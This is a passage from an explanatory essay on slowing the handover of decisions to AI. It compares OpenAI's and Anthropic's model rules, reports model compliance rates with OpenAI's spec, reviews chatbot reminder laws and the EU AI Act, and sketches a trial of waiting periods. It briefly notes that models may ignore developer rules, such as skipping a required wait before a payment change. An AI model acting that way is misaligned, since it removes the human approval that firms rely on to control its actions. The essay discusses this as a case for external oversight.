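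The new version also weakens one protection, at least formally. Models must still limit the side effects of their actions, but users can now explicitly override this rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in 2025. Mowshowitz finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. The payments request is a difficult case because a manager may still want to go ahead after careful thought.

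Under Anthropic's rules, Claude can voice concerns when it disagrees with how a user wants something done, but it should respect the user's wishes on matters that are theirs to decide. Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude when the person would endorse it on reflection. That test is sensible for one person, but it doesn't cover the combined effect of many separate decisions. Every firm in a country could, on reflection, endorse handing its own decisions to AI, and the combined result could still be one that nobody wanted.

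Models also don't always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI found that compliance with an earlier version of its Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't measure how often a model would skip a required wait. Still, a firm would be unwise to rely on the model alone. It is safer for ordinary software to withhold the password for the payment account until the director has approved the change.

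### Laws and trials

Some laws already require friction in AI products, mostly in companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of these chatbots to tell users at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder at the same interval for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break.

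These laws address emotional dependence, not delegation of control, and the reminders interrupt people without requiring a decision. In the one sec experiment, a message alone had no effect on viewing, which is a reason to expect little from the reminders. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day would also see about 60 reminders a month, enough to get used to them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a rule closer to the procedure's fifth step. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule keeps human reviewers confirming these matches, but it does not slow the decision to remove reviewers elsewhere.

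Nobody appears to have published a trial of, or a detailed proposal for, a cooling-off period before handing control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, including taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of key decisions, but write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Frischmann argues for friction in general but doesn't set out a procedure for decisions that hand control to AI.

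Most research on how people use AI has aims other than slowing decisions. Xu and colleagues used software to sort 1,223 papers from 2023 to early March 2026 and found that 67% of those from 2026 favoured making AI tools effortless to use. The share that defended human judgment fell from 19% in 2025 to 13% in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only ten weeks, which is too short to establish a trend.

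A provider could fairly easily run a trial in which it randomly chooses which business customers must wait three days and get a second approval before giving an AI system standing authority over a task. A year later, it would compare how many firms in each group had delegated the task. If 90% of firms delegate without the wait and 87% with it, the provider would need about 1,800 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to ask firms which tasks they had given to other providers. Otherwise, it would count a firm that went elsewhere as one that had changed its mind.
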